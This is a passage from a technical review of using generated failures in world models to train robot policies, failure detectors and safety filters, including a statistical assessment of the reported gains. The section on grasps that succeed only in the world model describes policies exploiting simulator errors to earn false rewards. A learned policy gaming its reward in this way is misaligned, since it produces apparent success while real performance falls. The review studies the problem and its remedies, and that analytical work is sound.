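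For a real robot arm moving a cup, the repair used 90 recorded failures. The number of predictions that looked more like a success than like the recorded failure fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. Three outside raters also judged the predicted videos from 15 of these tests. They saw a success in eight before the repair and in none afterwards.

Better predictions did not improve control. Cosmos Policy chooses actions as well as predicting their results, so training it on failed grasps can teach it to repeat them. In a kitchen simulator, it opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts at first, but in only 17 after 5,000 training steps.

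*FACT* (2026) addresses this problem in a similar model, which generates actions, future video and an estimate of task progress. Peng, Liang and colleagues train the model on a robot's failed attempts, but not to imitate the actions. The model learns from them only what the resulting video looks like and that progress should be low. They report fewer false successes after bad actions, and better performance as they add failure data, both in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. In their kitchen tests, Xu and colleagues also tried using failures without imitating the actions. Successful drawer openings rose only from 17 to 20 out of 30 attempts, but successful door closings recovered from 23 to 30.

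### Rewards in place of recordings

A viewer can often spot a mistake in a generated video without a recording of what should have happened, for example when a scanner rises with a gripper that has missed it. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such judgements to train a world model. It shifts the end point of a recorded robot movement, and the world model generates several videos of the result. A vision-language model, trained on 44,900 videos that people had checked for defects, then estimates the probability of a defect in the robot, the objects and their interaction. Reinforcement learning uses these estimates to make the world model more likely to generate low-defect videos.

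People found impossible interactions in 77 of DreamTrue's 160 test videos before this stage and in 10 afterwards. GE-Sim 2.0, which did not receive the training, had 12, so DreamTrue's lead over it is small. In a separate test on 240 action sequences from four VLAs in a simulator, DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model. This test matters more than the defect counts because a video can look plausible and still show the wrong result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may reward such videos when the contact is hidden.

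HF-WM, the model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, also learns from altered actions that have no matching videos. Two rewards score the videos it generates. One measures whether the robot follows the actions, and the other comes from a vision-language model that uses a checklist of physical errors, such as objects floating or passing through each other. With only the checklist reward, the model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, because a still scene can avoid these errors. Using both rewards prevented this, but this training stage raised PSNR by only 0.25 decibels, compared with 3.5 decibels from adding 83,000 recordings of human hands to the earlier training.

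### How many failures are enough

Using world models to supply rare events involves some circularity, because a model learns to depict an event from examples of it. Steering a driving model towards a crash worked less well when the model had no extra training on collisions. FailureGen, by Santhosh and colleagues, also requires recorded failures before it can generate more.

The starting set can be fairly small for common mistakes. CureWM used 90 failures for one task on a real arm, the WorldReforge mixture experiment used 768 one-second segments, and PlayWorld showed a benefit after six hours of play. These amounts worked in particular settings, and the minimum could be lower. A few examples may be enough because the model has already learned from web video what a fall looks like.

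The number of failures needed also depends on how well the training generalizes. WorldReforge's gains extended to nine new objects within the same simulator. But Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit for picking up a cube when they repaired a model with failures from the cup task, so each new task may need its own failures.

DreamTrue and HF-WM do not need recorded failures, but they rely on a judge that can recognise a wrong result. People can easily see that a floating scanner is wrong, but they would find it much harder to say how far hot oil should splash or whether a particular squeeze should break a glass.

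Developers can also provoke a missed grasp by moving the gripper, but they cannot do this for an event that depends on chance. If a grip that looks secure slips once in 10,000 attempts, collecting even 90 examples would take tens of thousands of robot hours. Nobody can ethically record even a few injuries, which leaves simulation, accident footage and tests with dummies as possible sources.

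## Training policies and safety filters on imagined failures

Generated failures make a robot safer only if they are used for training. The policy can practise inside the world model and learn to avoid actions that fail there. A separate program, called a safety filter, can learn which situations end badly whatever the robot does, and take over before the robot enters one. People can also watch generated accidents and label them as unacceptable before the robot moves. Errors in the world model carry over into each approach, and training on too many generated hazards can make a robot too cautious to do its job.

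### Practising inside the world model

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and on a real robot somebody has to supervise each one and reset the scene. *World-VLA-Loop* moves the attempts into generated video. For each task, the developers collect about 50 successful recordings and 50 near-successes, in which the robot fails only because the gripper is slightly out of place. They fine-tune the world model on both and the policy, a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, on the successes. Training then repeats four steps:

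1. The policy receives a real starting image and outputs a sequence of 24 actions.
2. The world model generates the resulting frames, and the policy responds to them with its next actions until the attempt ends.
3. A small network attached to the world model, called a reward head, predicts whether the attempt succeeded.
4. After a group of eight attempts, the program makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

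The fourth step uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, use the same algorithm and give each attempt k this score, or advantage:

Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ

Here rₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54. A cap limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from a hazard it never survives.

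Before this training, OpenVLA-OFT put a cup on a plate in 13.3% of 30 real attempts and pushed a cube into a dustpan in 26.7%. One round of training raised these rates to 36.7% and 40.0%. The developers then added the improved policy's real attempts to the world model's training data and trained the original policy again, which raised the rates to 50.0% and 53.3%. Both rounds began with the same policy, which suggests that the second gain came from the better world model, but the gain was only four more successes on each task.

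An ablation removed the near-successes to measure their effect on the world model. The generated video showed the correct outcome for 90% of test attempts on the real robot with the near-successes and 54% without them, which is close to guessing if successes and failures were about equally common. The ablation did not include training a policy in the weaker model, so it does not measure how many additional successes on the real robot came from using the near-successes.

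### Learning from failures or only from successes

A policy can also benefit from failures it never trains on. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used real failures to correct the world model and trained the policy only on successes. In each of two rounds, they recorded 50 real attempts for each of five kinds of task, including scooping snacks and wiping a whiteboard. They fine-tuned the world model, Ctrl-World, on these recordings and used it to generate 500 attempts per kind of task. A vision-language model selected the successes, and the policy, π0.5, learned to imitate them along with the real successes. In effect, the system starts from a scene where the robot failed and searches for a way to succeed.

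When Guo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on expert demonstrations alone, it showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data reduced this to one. The final policy's average success rate was 39.2 percentage points higher than the original policy's and 11.6 points higher than that of a policy trained on real successes alone. The 11.6-point gain is the better estimate of what the generated attempts contributed.

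Reinforcement learning also uses generated failures to discourage the actions that led to them. Sharma and colleagues compared it with imitation of generated successes on a real robot, and with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a physics simulator:

| Task | Original policy | Imitation of generated successes | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
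| Open a drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the world model did better than the one trained in SIMPLER on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had practised in replicas of these exact scenes. But the two policies also received different rewards, because the original policy completed most tasks in SIMPLER too rarely to learn from a pass-or-fail reward.

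*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on a bell-pressing task in the RoboTwin simulator. From a fixed set of starting positions, imitating successful attempts raised the success rate from 71% to 91%, and reinforcement learning on both successes and failures raised it to 92%. From random starting positions, imitation raised it only from 72.7% to 76.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 93.8%. Learning from both kinds of outcome therefore seems to help most in unfamiliar situations. But neither comparison isolates the effect of learning from failures, because reinforcement learning also keeps generating new attempts as the policy changes.

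### Scoring each movement

A single verdict at the end of an attempt does not identify the movement that caused a failure. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, therefore score every short sequence of actions. Their world model generates the next H frames, and a second network, the value model, estimates how promising each frame looks:

A = average of V over the next H frames − V(current frame)

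If the current value is 0.5 and the next frames average 0.3 because a brick is slipping, the advantage is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The policy trains on each action together with its advantage, so it learns from both good and bad actions. When it has to act, it generates an action conditioned on the highest advantage. The imagined sequences don't need to reach the end of the task, so RISE generates at most two action sequences in a row from any recorded state.

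The value model first learns to estimate how far a demonstration has progressed. This estimate tends to rise smoothly even when something goes wrong, so Yang and colleagues add a second training target based on successes and failures:

target for V(now) = r + γ V(next)

The reward r is +1 at the end of a success, −1 at the end of a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor. Repeated training passes the −1 backwards from the failure to the moments that led to it.

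RISE succeeded in 85% of real attempts at sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, 85% at packing a backpack and 95% at closing a box. RECAP, which trained the same base policy on the same recordings but without generated attempts, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 60%.

The ablations used the brick task, on which the full system scored 70%. Removing the second training target, which gave the value model its only exposure to failures, cut the score to 35%. The robot still picked up and placed 98.75% of the bricks, as before, but the share it sorted correctly fell from 92% to 72%. The failure signal mainly taught the policy which bin to use, and grasping had little room to improve.

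Another ablation supports practising from generated states. The policy succeeded 35% of the time with recorded data alone, 40% when it also tried new actions from recorded states, and 70% when it could continue from frames the world model generated. Those frames can show the robot off its usual path, so they may provide some of the same benefit as recovery data.

### Grasps that succeed only in the world model

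A robot policy can learn to exploit errors in its world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-extinguishing agent did. Suppose a careful grasp works 30% of the time in both reality and the model, while closing the gripper beside the cup works 90% of the time in the model and never in reality. Reinforcement learning in the model will favour the second action, so the success rate measured there will climb from 30% towards 90% while the real success rate falls towards zero.

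GRPO makes rare false successes especially influential. If all eight attempts should fail but the world model shows one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, the highest possible in a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards. The policy therefore learns most strongly from a lone success in a hard situation, where optimism bias is most likely to produce false successes.

This happened in the first round of *World-VLA-Loop*. The policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model did not represent positions accurately enough to show that this would fail. Training the world model on the policy's real attempts corrected the problem. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern during training, as success inside the world model kept rising while success in the reference environment, the LIBERO simulator, lagged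 behind.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether such a world model needs more data or different data. When it was trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy, the trained policy succeeded in 77.5% of attempts on two groups of tasks. Replacing 1,000 of those recordings with ones from the partly trained policy raised the rate to 82.5%. Since the total stayed the same, the gain came from including the partly trained policy's behavior in the world model's training data.

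Some generated attempts also started from real frames recorded shortly before the policy usually fails. The world model then has to predict only the decisive moment, before its errors build up. Without these starts, the success rate fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduce the reward when the generated video looks unreliable:

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

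H is a network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the video departs from reality, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With H at 0.6, a success counts as 0.82 if α is 0.3 and as 0.4 if α is 1. On a real G1 humanoid, the method raised successes from 27 to 32 out of 40, compared with 29 for Jiang and colleagues' method.

In simulation, the weaker penalty worked best for two groups of tasks and the stronger one for a third, where the generated videos were less reliable. A penalty that is too strong discards attempts that look odd but would still train the policy correctly. The formula also can't correct false failures, because their reward is already zero and multiplying it has no effect. A policy can therefore still learn to avoid a safe action that the world model wrongly shows as dangerous.

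*DexWAC* (2026) warns that 50 recordings per task cannot cover every contact that a policy might try, and calls for ways to stop training before the policy starts exploiting the world model's errors. The simplest way is to test the policy regularly in a reference environment and stop when its success there no longer rises with its success in the world model.

### A boundary around unavoidable failure

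A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and overrides it when necessary. It has to act before the failure itself, because a robot may pass the point of no return while everything still looks normal. Suppose a robot is pushing a cup that is 4 cm from the edge of a table. If the cup is moving slowly, braking as hard as possible stops it 1 cm from the edge. If it is moving fast, the same braking leaves it 2 cm over the edge, so the filter would have needed to act sooner.

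Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating where that point lies. It starts with a safety margin l(z), which is positive when state z is safe and negative when a failure has occurred. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over future times of l ]

The slow cup has a value of 1 and the fast cup a value of −2. A negative value means that no action can prevent the failure. For a robot that works from camera images, the filter learns these values in a world model:

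1. People label recorded situations as safe or failed, and a network learns the margin l from the labels.
2. The world model predicts the compressed state that each action would lead to.
3. The program sets the value of the current state to the smaller of its margin and the best value the robot can reach next: V(zₜ) = min{ l(zₜ), max over a of V(zₜ₊₁) }.
4. It repeats this over many generated sequences until danger at the end of a sequence has lowered the values of the states that lead there.

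In practice, the calculation includes a discount factor so that the values converge. The same training produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. When the robot is running, the filter allows the ordinary policy's action if the predicted next state has a value above a threshold δ. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

The filter's main weakness is that it learns all this from the world model. If the model shows cups stopping sooner than they really do, the filter places the boundary too close to the edge and intervenes too late.

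### Adjusting the filter when predictions prove wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, make the filter more cautious whenever the world model has recently been wrong. At each step, the program compares the predicted compressed state ẑ with the state z that it infers from the new camera images:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The method uses recent errors to choose a radius q around the next predicted state. The filter then acts on the lowest value within that radius instead of the value at the prediction itself. StressDream similarly searches for a bad outcome, but it searches over random noise rather than nearby states.

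The radius adapts to meet a target error rate. In the experiments, Cao and Bansal allowed the real error to exceed the radius in about 20% of steps. After each step where this happens, the program lowers a running allowance by 0.04, which makes the radius larger. After any other step, it raises the allowance by 0.01. These changes balance when the error exceeds the radius in one step out of five. A fixed maximum radius keeps the search from reaching states that make no physical sense.

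Earlier filters infer the world model's reliability from less direct signals. UNISafe uses disagreement among several predictors, but these can all make the same mistake. In a simulation, a car entered a slippery area and travelled 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The predictors' disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, which checks whether the filter's values are consistent with one another. Those values can be consistent even when the world model is wrong. The prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

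The real robot arm's task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team trained the world model on 350 successes and 150 failures, then replayed recorded actions under each filter, for 480 runs in total, to count the failures it prevented and the successes it preserved. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one. The search takes about 40 milliseconds per step, which fits within the 67 available at 15 steps per second.

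The paper proves a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that, in a run of T steps, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of them. For 100 steps, or about seven seconds, that limit is 62%. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that the method does not formally guarantee safety. The method must observe an error before it can react, so it offers little protection if the accident is the first thing the model predicts wrongly.

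### Asking people about accidents before they happen

It is hard to write a formula for a margin or reward that covers everything people consider unsafe. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, which generates hypothetical behaviour in a learned model, asks a person to rate it and trains a reward model on the ratings. An agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

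ReQueST searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the person: behaviour with a high predicted reward, behaviour with a low one, behaviour on which several reward models disagree, and behaviour unlike anything the person has already rated. The high-reward examples help prevent the agent from exploiting the reward model, because a person can reject a trick before the agent uses it. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game.

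Rahtz, Varma and colleagues extended it to a 3D world, using feedback from real people, in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). They trained a neural simulator on recordings of contractors exploring the world safely, so that it could generate what an agent would see. Contractors then rated generated behaviour, and the researchers used these ratings to train a reward model that guided an agent in collecting objects. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning, which has to experience accidents to learn from them.

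This approach depends on the simulator showing something that people recognise as dangerous. The simulator may be able to do this without any recorded accidents, since a person can object to an agent walking towards a cliff without seeing it fall. Grasps are harder to judge, because a safe grasp and an unsafe one may differ by only a few millimetres and the simulator may show the wrong result.

Recent systems largely use models to rate attempts, because reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can provide. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o without further training. Guo and colleagues found a general vision-language model too inaccurate and fine-tuned it on attempts that people had labelled. *World-VLA-Loop* compared two judges on generated videos of three tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the outcome correctly in 84%, 58% and 84% of cases, and the reward head did so in 88%, 90% and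 94%. These judges mostly decide whether a task succeeded, so a robot that completes the task while brushing a knife against someone's hand could receive a full score. Detecting hazards still requires a separate question about safety or a human viewer, as in Google DeepMind's tests with the Veo simulator.

### How generated danger makes a robot too cautious

Hazards are rare in reality but can be common in generated training data, and this changes what a warning sign means to the robot. Suppose a cue, such as a glint on the table, is 100 times as likely when a blade is present as when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the cue are the odds beforehand multiplied by 100:

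| Share of situations with a hazard | Odds before the cue | Odds after the cue | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (reality) | 1 to 9,999 | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 2 (training data) | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A policy trained on the second mixture will treat every glint as almost certainly a blade. If a glint appears in every hazardous scene and 1% of safe ones, the robot will stop about 101 times in 10,000 situations, and 100 of those stops will be unnecessary.

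A robot may still be right to stop at a 1% chance of danger. If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance exceeds about 0.1%. If a broken cup is only 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%, so the robot should carry on at 1%. A developer can choose a sensible threshold only if the robot estimates the danger accurately.

One remedy is to reweight the training data so that each hazardous example counts about one ten-thousandth as much as a safe one. This restores the real odds, but it also removes most of the influence that the generated examples were supposed to have. For a filter or detector that outputs a probability, it is better to train on the balanced data and correct the result afterwards:

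corrected odds = model's odds × (real hazard odds / training hazard odds)

In the example, 100 × (1/9,999) gives the correct 1%. A VLA usually outputs actions rather than a probability of danger, so its output can't be corrected this way, and the mixture of its training data matters more.

Success on ordinary tasks fell in *ROBOSHACKLES*, where half the training examples were hazardous, and rose in *XPACE*, where recovery data made up 8%. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the best share of hazardous or recovery data.

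RISE is a more controlled test, although it varied the mix of recorded and generated attempts, not of safe and hazardous ones. Brick-sorting success was 5% when a tenth of the training data was recorded, 25% at three tenths, 50% at six tenths and 30% at nine tenths. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy forgot its skills when it had too little recorded data and could not explore when it had too much. Narrow practice can also cause forgetting. When Sharma and colleagues trained a policy from a single image of a drawer, its success at closing that drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks.

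Caution also has drawbacks in world models and filters. When Guo and colleagues added the policy's own attempts to their world model's training data, the number of real successes it predicted as failures rose from two to four out of 30. This increase was small compared with the ten false successes that the change removed. The drawback was larger when Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure. The gap between their model's scores for good and bad actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 when the labels matched the outcomes.

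Cao and Bansal tested safety filters in a simulated task where a robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters, but it treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, so it intervened repeatedly until the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more attempts unfinished under these conditions, because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. Recovery data that starts where the safety policy returns control might reduce the number of unfinished attempts.

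Calibrated thresholds can limit unnecessary stops, but they depend on knowing how often hazards really occur. If the true rate in the example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same glint would mean a 9% chance of danger. The world model's own probabilities are unreliable, so developers have to estimate this rate from accident records or the logs of working robots.

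## How strong the evidence for improved robustness is

Training on generated failures has raised robots' success rates in several real-world trials, and the largest gains are too big to be luck. It is much less clear what caused the gains, or whether the robots would cope with dangers unlike those in their training. There is hardly any evidence that robots trained this way cause less harm.

The table shows the main results. It compares Dream2Fix with Gemini 3 Flash, and each of the other systems with either an earlier version of itself or a copy that did not use the generated data.

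| System | What the developers trained | Test | Trials per condition | Gain | Did the test hazards resemble the generated ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream2Fix, Li and colleagues | Corrector | Real arm | 50 in each of two settings | Recoveries: 46% against 36%, and 40% against 30% | Partly: real failures, but the corrector knows only the four generated types |
| FailureGen, Santhosh and colleagues | Detector | Real video | 36 failures, 41 clean episodes | Failures detected: 28 to 33; false alarms: 5 to 0 | Yes: same task, same three types |
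| WM-DAgger, Yu and colleagues | Policy | Real arm | 30 | Pushing a bag, five demonstrations: 27% to 93% | No staged hazards |
| *XPACE* | Policy | Real humanoid | 60 over three tasks | 61.7% to 86.7% | No staged hazards |
| StressDream, Seo and colleagues | Policy | Real arm | 120 over six tasks | 39% to 71% | Yes: same tasks, same bad outcomes |
| *World-VLA-Loop* | Policy | Real robot | 30 per task | 13% to 50%, and 27% to 53% | Yes: same tasks |
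| *ROBOSHACKLES* | Policy | Edited images | No robot runs | Movement in hazardous scenes: 98.9% to 9.7% | Yes: same image editor |

None of these gains comes from a test designed around a type of danger missing from the generated data. The results therefore support only the claim that robots get better at handling tasks and failures similar to the ones they practised.

### How much could be luck

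FailureGen's detector caught 33 of 36 failures after training with generated clips, while the best detector trained on real data alone caught 28. If both detectors were equally good and each had faced its own 36 failures, chance alone would split their 11 misses at least this unevenly, in either direction, 19% of the time. This p-value of 0.19 is well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

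This calculation (Fisher's exact test) ignores the fact that both detectors watched the same recordings. A paired test is more suitable. It sets aside the failures that both detectors caught or both missed, and asks whether one detector won significantly more of the disagreements. Santhosh and colleagues give only the totals, which leave four possibilities:

| Caught only with generated clips | Caught only without them | Paired p-value |
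|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

Readers can't tell which row is right without a result for each failure, but no row has a p-value below 0.05. The pairing is known for false alarms because the detector with generated clips raised none. The other detector raised five, so all five disagreements favor the detector with generated clips, and the p-value is again 0.06.

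Counting missed failures and false alarms together, the new detector made 3 errors and the other made 13. A paired test on these totals gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, whichever row is right. The new detector is therefore probably better on recordings like these, although this combined comparison was not planned in advance. The p-value also reflects only chance in the choice of test recordings, and training the same detector again might give a different score.

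*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on the same 1,506 simulated tasks, with one attempt at each, and reports the counts needed for a paired test. When the camera moved, one new policy succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and failed on nine that the baseline completed. A paired test on these counts gives a p-value below one in a billion. For a version built on another model, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

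StressDream's result is much firmer than FailureGen's. With 120 attempts per policy, the standard error of the difference between 39% and 71% is:

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 120 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 120) ≈ 0.061

The gain of 32 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 44 points (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). This interval treats the 120 attempts as independent and applies only to these six tasks. A more cautious test counts each task once. If the training made no difference, the probability of all six tasks changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03.

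The same formula gives *XPACE*'s gain of 25 points an interval of about 10 to 40 points. Dream2Fix's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is less certain. Even if all 50 runs in each setting count, Dream2Fix recovered in 43 of 100 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 33 of 100, a difference with a p-value of about 0.2.

### Three missing comparisons

Even a statistically solid gain may come from something other than the generated hazards. Adding generated failures also gives a model more video and often more training, and either could help by itself. Comparing it with a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary generated video would show how much the failures contributed.

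None of the studies in the table reports this comparison for its main result. FailureGen's best detector was trained on 233 examples of a failure in progress, 128 of them generated, while the detectors it was compared with had 105. In the tests on ViFailback, the generated data also included clips in which the robot repeated the motion from the successful recording, so some of the improvement there may have come from additional ordinary video.

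The comparison is feasible. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had people record demonstrations by controlling a robot inside a world model. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the mixture from all real to all generated. Policies trained on each mixture performed about equally well on real robots. The world model runs at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, so producing a matching set of ordinary clips need not take much computing power.

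A more practical test would compare the generated examples with an equal number from real failures, to show whether the world model saves any work. The 29 failures in FailureGen's training recordings supplied 105 examples, or about 3.6 each. At that rate, about 35 more recorded failures would match the 128 generated examples, and an operator could produce them by dropping reels on purpose. If those recordings produced the same gain, generating the clips would have saved little effort, especially since the team first had to adapt a world model. Generation is easier to justify for failures that are dangerous to stage.

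*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) offers some evidence that a world model can make better use of limited simulator data. In one experiment, a policy practised inside a pretrained world model that had been adapted with 500 episodes from a physics simulator, and it reached an average success rate of 66.0%. Practising directly in the simulator for about 2,500 episodes led to 58.8%, even though the simulator supplied correct rewards. However, the study concerns ordinary tasks, and the 500 episodes do not include the world model's earlier training.

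### Failures from a physics simulator

Developers can also skip the video world model and produce failures in a physics simulator. Three systems do this:

- **AHA** disturbs the robot's actions in a simulator and uses the results to train a vision-language model that detects and explains failures. Its dataset has about 49,000 examples. A typical explanation is that the gripper rotated by the wrong angle.
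- **FailSafe** pairs each simulated failure with a recovery that a robot can carry out, and runs the recovery in the simulator to confirm that it works.
- **Guardian** adds failures built from real recordings to its simulated ones, for a total of more than 36,000 examples. They cover mistakes in planning as well as in movement.

*Guardian* (2025) reports that its detector outperformed the other models it compared on three sets of real recordings. The detector also improved a robot system controlled by a language model on tasks that were not in its training data, both in simulation and on a real robot. These results weaken the argument that failures must look photorealistic to be useful, but the real recordings in *Guardian*'s dataset may explain part of them.

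Li and colleagues criticise simulated failures because the images differ from real ones, and because models trained on them often diagnose an error without giving a usable correction. The second criticism does not apply to FailSafe. In one respect, FailSafe's labels are more reliable than Dream2Fix's, because FailSafe tests every correction in the simulator.

No study appears to compare the two approaches directly. Li and colleagues compare the size and labels of their dataset with AHA's, but they test their model only against general-purpose vision-language models. Santhosh and colleagues discuss AHA, FailSafe and Guardian without testing against any of them. The closest result comes from Sharma and colleagues, who compared practice in a world model with practice in a simulator, but without generated hazards.

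A fair test would apply the same altered actions in a simulator and in a world model, train an identical detector on each set of videos, and score both detectors on real failures. Nobody knows whether the simulator's more accurate physics or the world model's more realistic images would matter more.

### Starting from failures that really happened

Researchers can test robustness independently by putting a policy into a situation that no training generator designed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, ran six policies in the LIBERO simulator and collected the states in which they had gone wrong. The benchmark restores such a state and asks a policy to finish the original task. It contains 2,178 of these starting points, at four levels of difficulty:

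1. The scene has hardly changed, so the robot can simply repeat the action.
2. The object has moved slightly, so the robot has to adapt its action.
3. The object is no longer usable as it is. For example, the robot must put a displaced bowl back in position before it can continue.
4. Something else is now in the way, and the robot has to clear it first.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of ordinary LIBERO attempts. Its average recovery rate across four groups of tasks was 48% for failures at the easiest level, 26% at the next, 14% at the third and 5% at the hardest. On the most varied group of tasks, none of the six policies tested recovered from any failure at the hardest level. These recovery rates are low partly because the benchmark selects situations in which similar policies had already failed.

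The benchmark also produced the clearest negative result so far. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries by remote control, and the team trained two policies on these together with the ordinary demonstrations:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks, before | Ordinary tasks, after | Recovery, before | Recovery, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 86.5% | 87.2% | 17.8% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.6% | 23.0% | 25.4% |

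The extra data helped a little with recovery and made almost no difference to ordinary tasks. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on ordinary tasks, but GR00T N1.5 failed 13.5% of the time and still gained less than one point. The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate before training as 20.8%, but the scores for the four groups average 23.0%.

A much simpler change worked about as well for OpenVLA-OFT. When Liu and colleagues gave it the first image of the task alongside the current one, its recovery rate rose to 26.8% without any recovery data. The first image may help the policy detect what has moved. The same change raised GR00T N1.5's rate by only about one percentage point. Policies also recovered more often when they executed fewer actions before taking a new image of the scene.

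These recoveries came from people, so the result is not direct evidence against training on generated ones, but it conflicts with the large gains in WM-DAgger, where recovery data improved ordinary success. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues train a policy to correct small deviations before it disturbs the object, whereas Liu and colleagues train it to repair a situation that has already gone wrong. Another reason could be that WM-DAgger's policies started from as few as one demonstration and failed most of the time, which left far more errors to prevent. Neither explanation has been tested.

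### Disturbed scenes and new hazards

LIBERO-Plus, an older and more widely used benchmark, alters the scene before the robot starts. According to *See What Matters* (2026), it has 10,030 test tasks with seven types of change: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. It also provides more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in disturbed scenes for training. A new camera angle or a darker room isn't a hazard, though either can make a robot fail.

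Policies can score well on these tests without training on any failures. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) trained on LIBERO's official demonstrations and succeeded in 87.8% of the tests. PatchWAM, the policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), reached 80.2% after ordinary training and 91.8% after training on disturbed scenes. Training a policy to predict what will happen next has a smaller effect. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), three versions of this training raised a score of 71.8% by about two points, but two of them made the policy less able to handle a changed starting pose.

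No policy trained on generated hazards appears to have a published score on LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-Recover. The closest related system, FAVOR (*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, 2026), compares what a policy predicted with what the camera then shows, and issues a corrective instruction when the difference threatens the task. FAVOR reduced failures on LIBERO-Plus, but it leaves the policy unchanged rather than training it on generated accidents.

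Results on LIBERO-Plus also give reason to doubt that practice with one type of disturbance prepares a robot for another. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports that a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the benchmark's disturbed recordings succeeded in 92.8% of tests with a moved camera but only 30.3% with a changed starting pose. *ΔWAM* shows the opposite pattern, with 60.9% for the camera and 96.2% for the starting pose. A model can therefore have a serious weakness that isn't apparent from its overall robustness score.

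Xu and colleagues repaired a world model with failures from one group of LIBERO tasks, and the improvement partly transferred to other groups. They measured how often the model scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one, where 50% is guessing. The rate rose from 52% to 63% on a second group of tasks and from 47% to 59% on a third, but it stayed near 49% on longer tasks. Leaving individual types of failure out of the training data also had uneven effects. The repair again did not improve control. The repaired model completed 96.6% of its tasks, compared with 96.8% for a copy given the same amount of training on the original data.

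All of this evidence concerns clumsy handling or altered scenes. We do not yet know whether practice around knives makes a robot more careful around hot pans.

### Success, recovery and harm

"More robust" can mean that a robot completes more tasks, recovers faster or causes less harm. These need to be measured separately. A robot that moves faster may finish more tasks but also hit people more often, while one that never moves causes no harm but completes no tasks.

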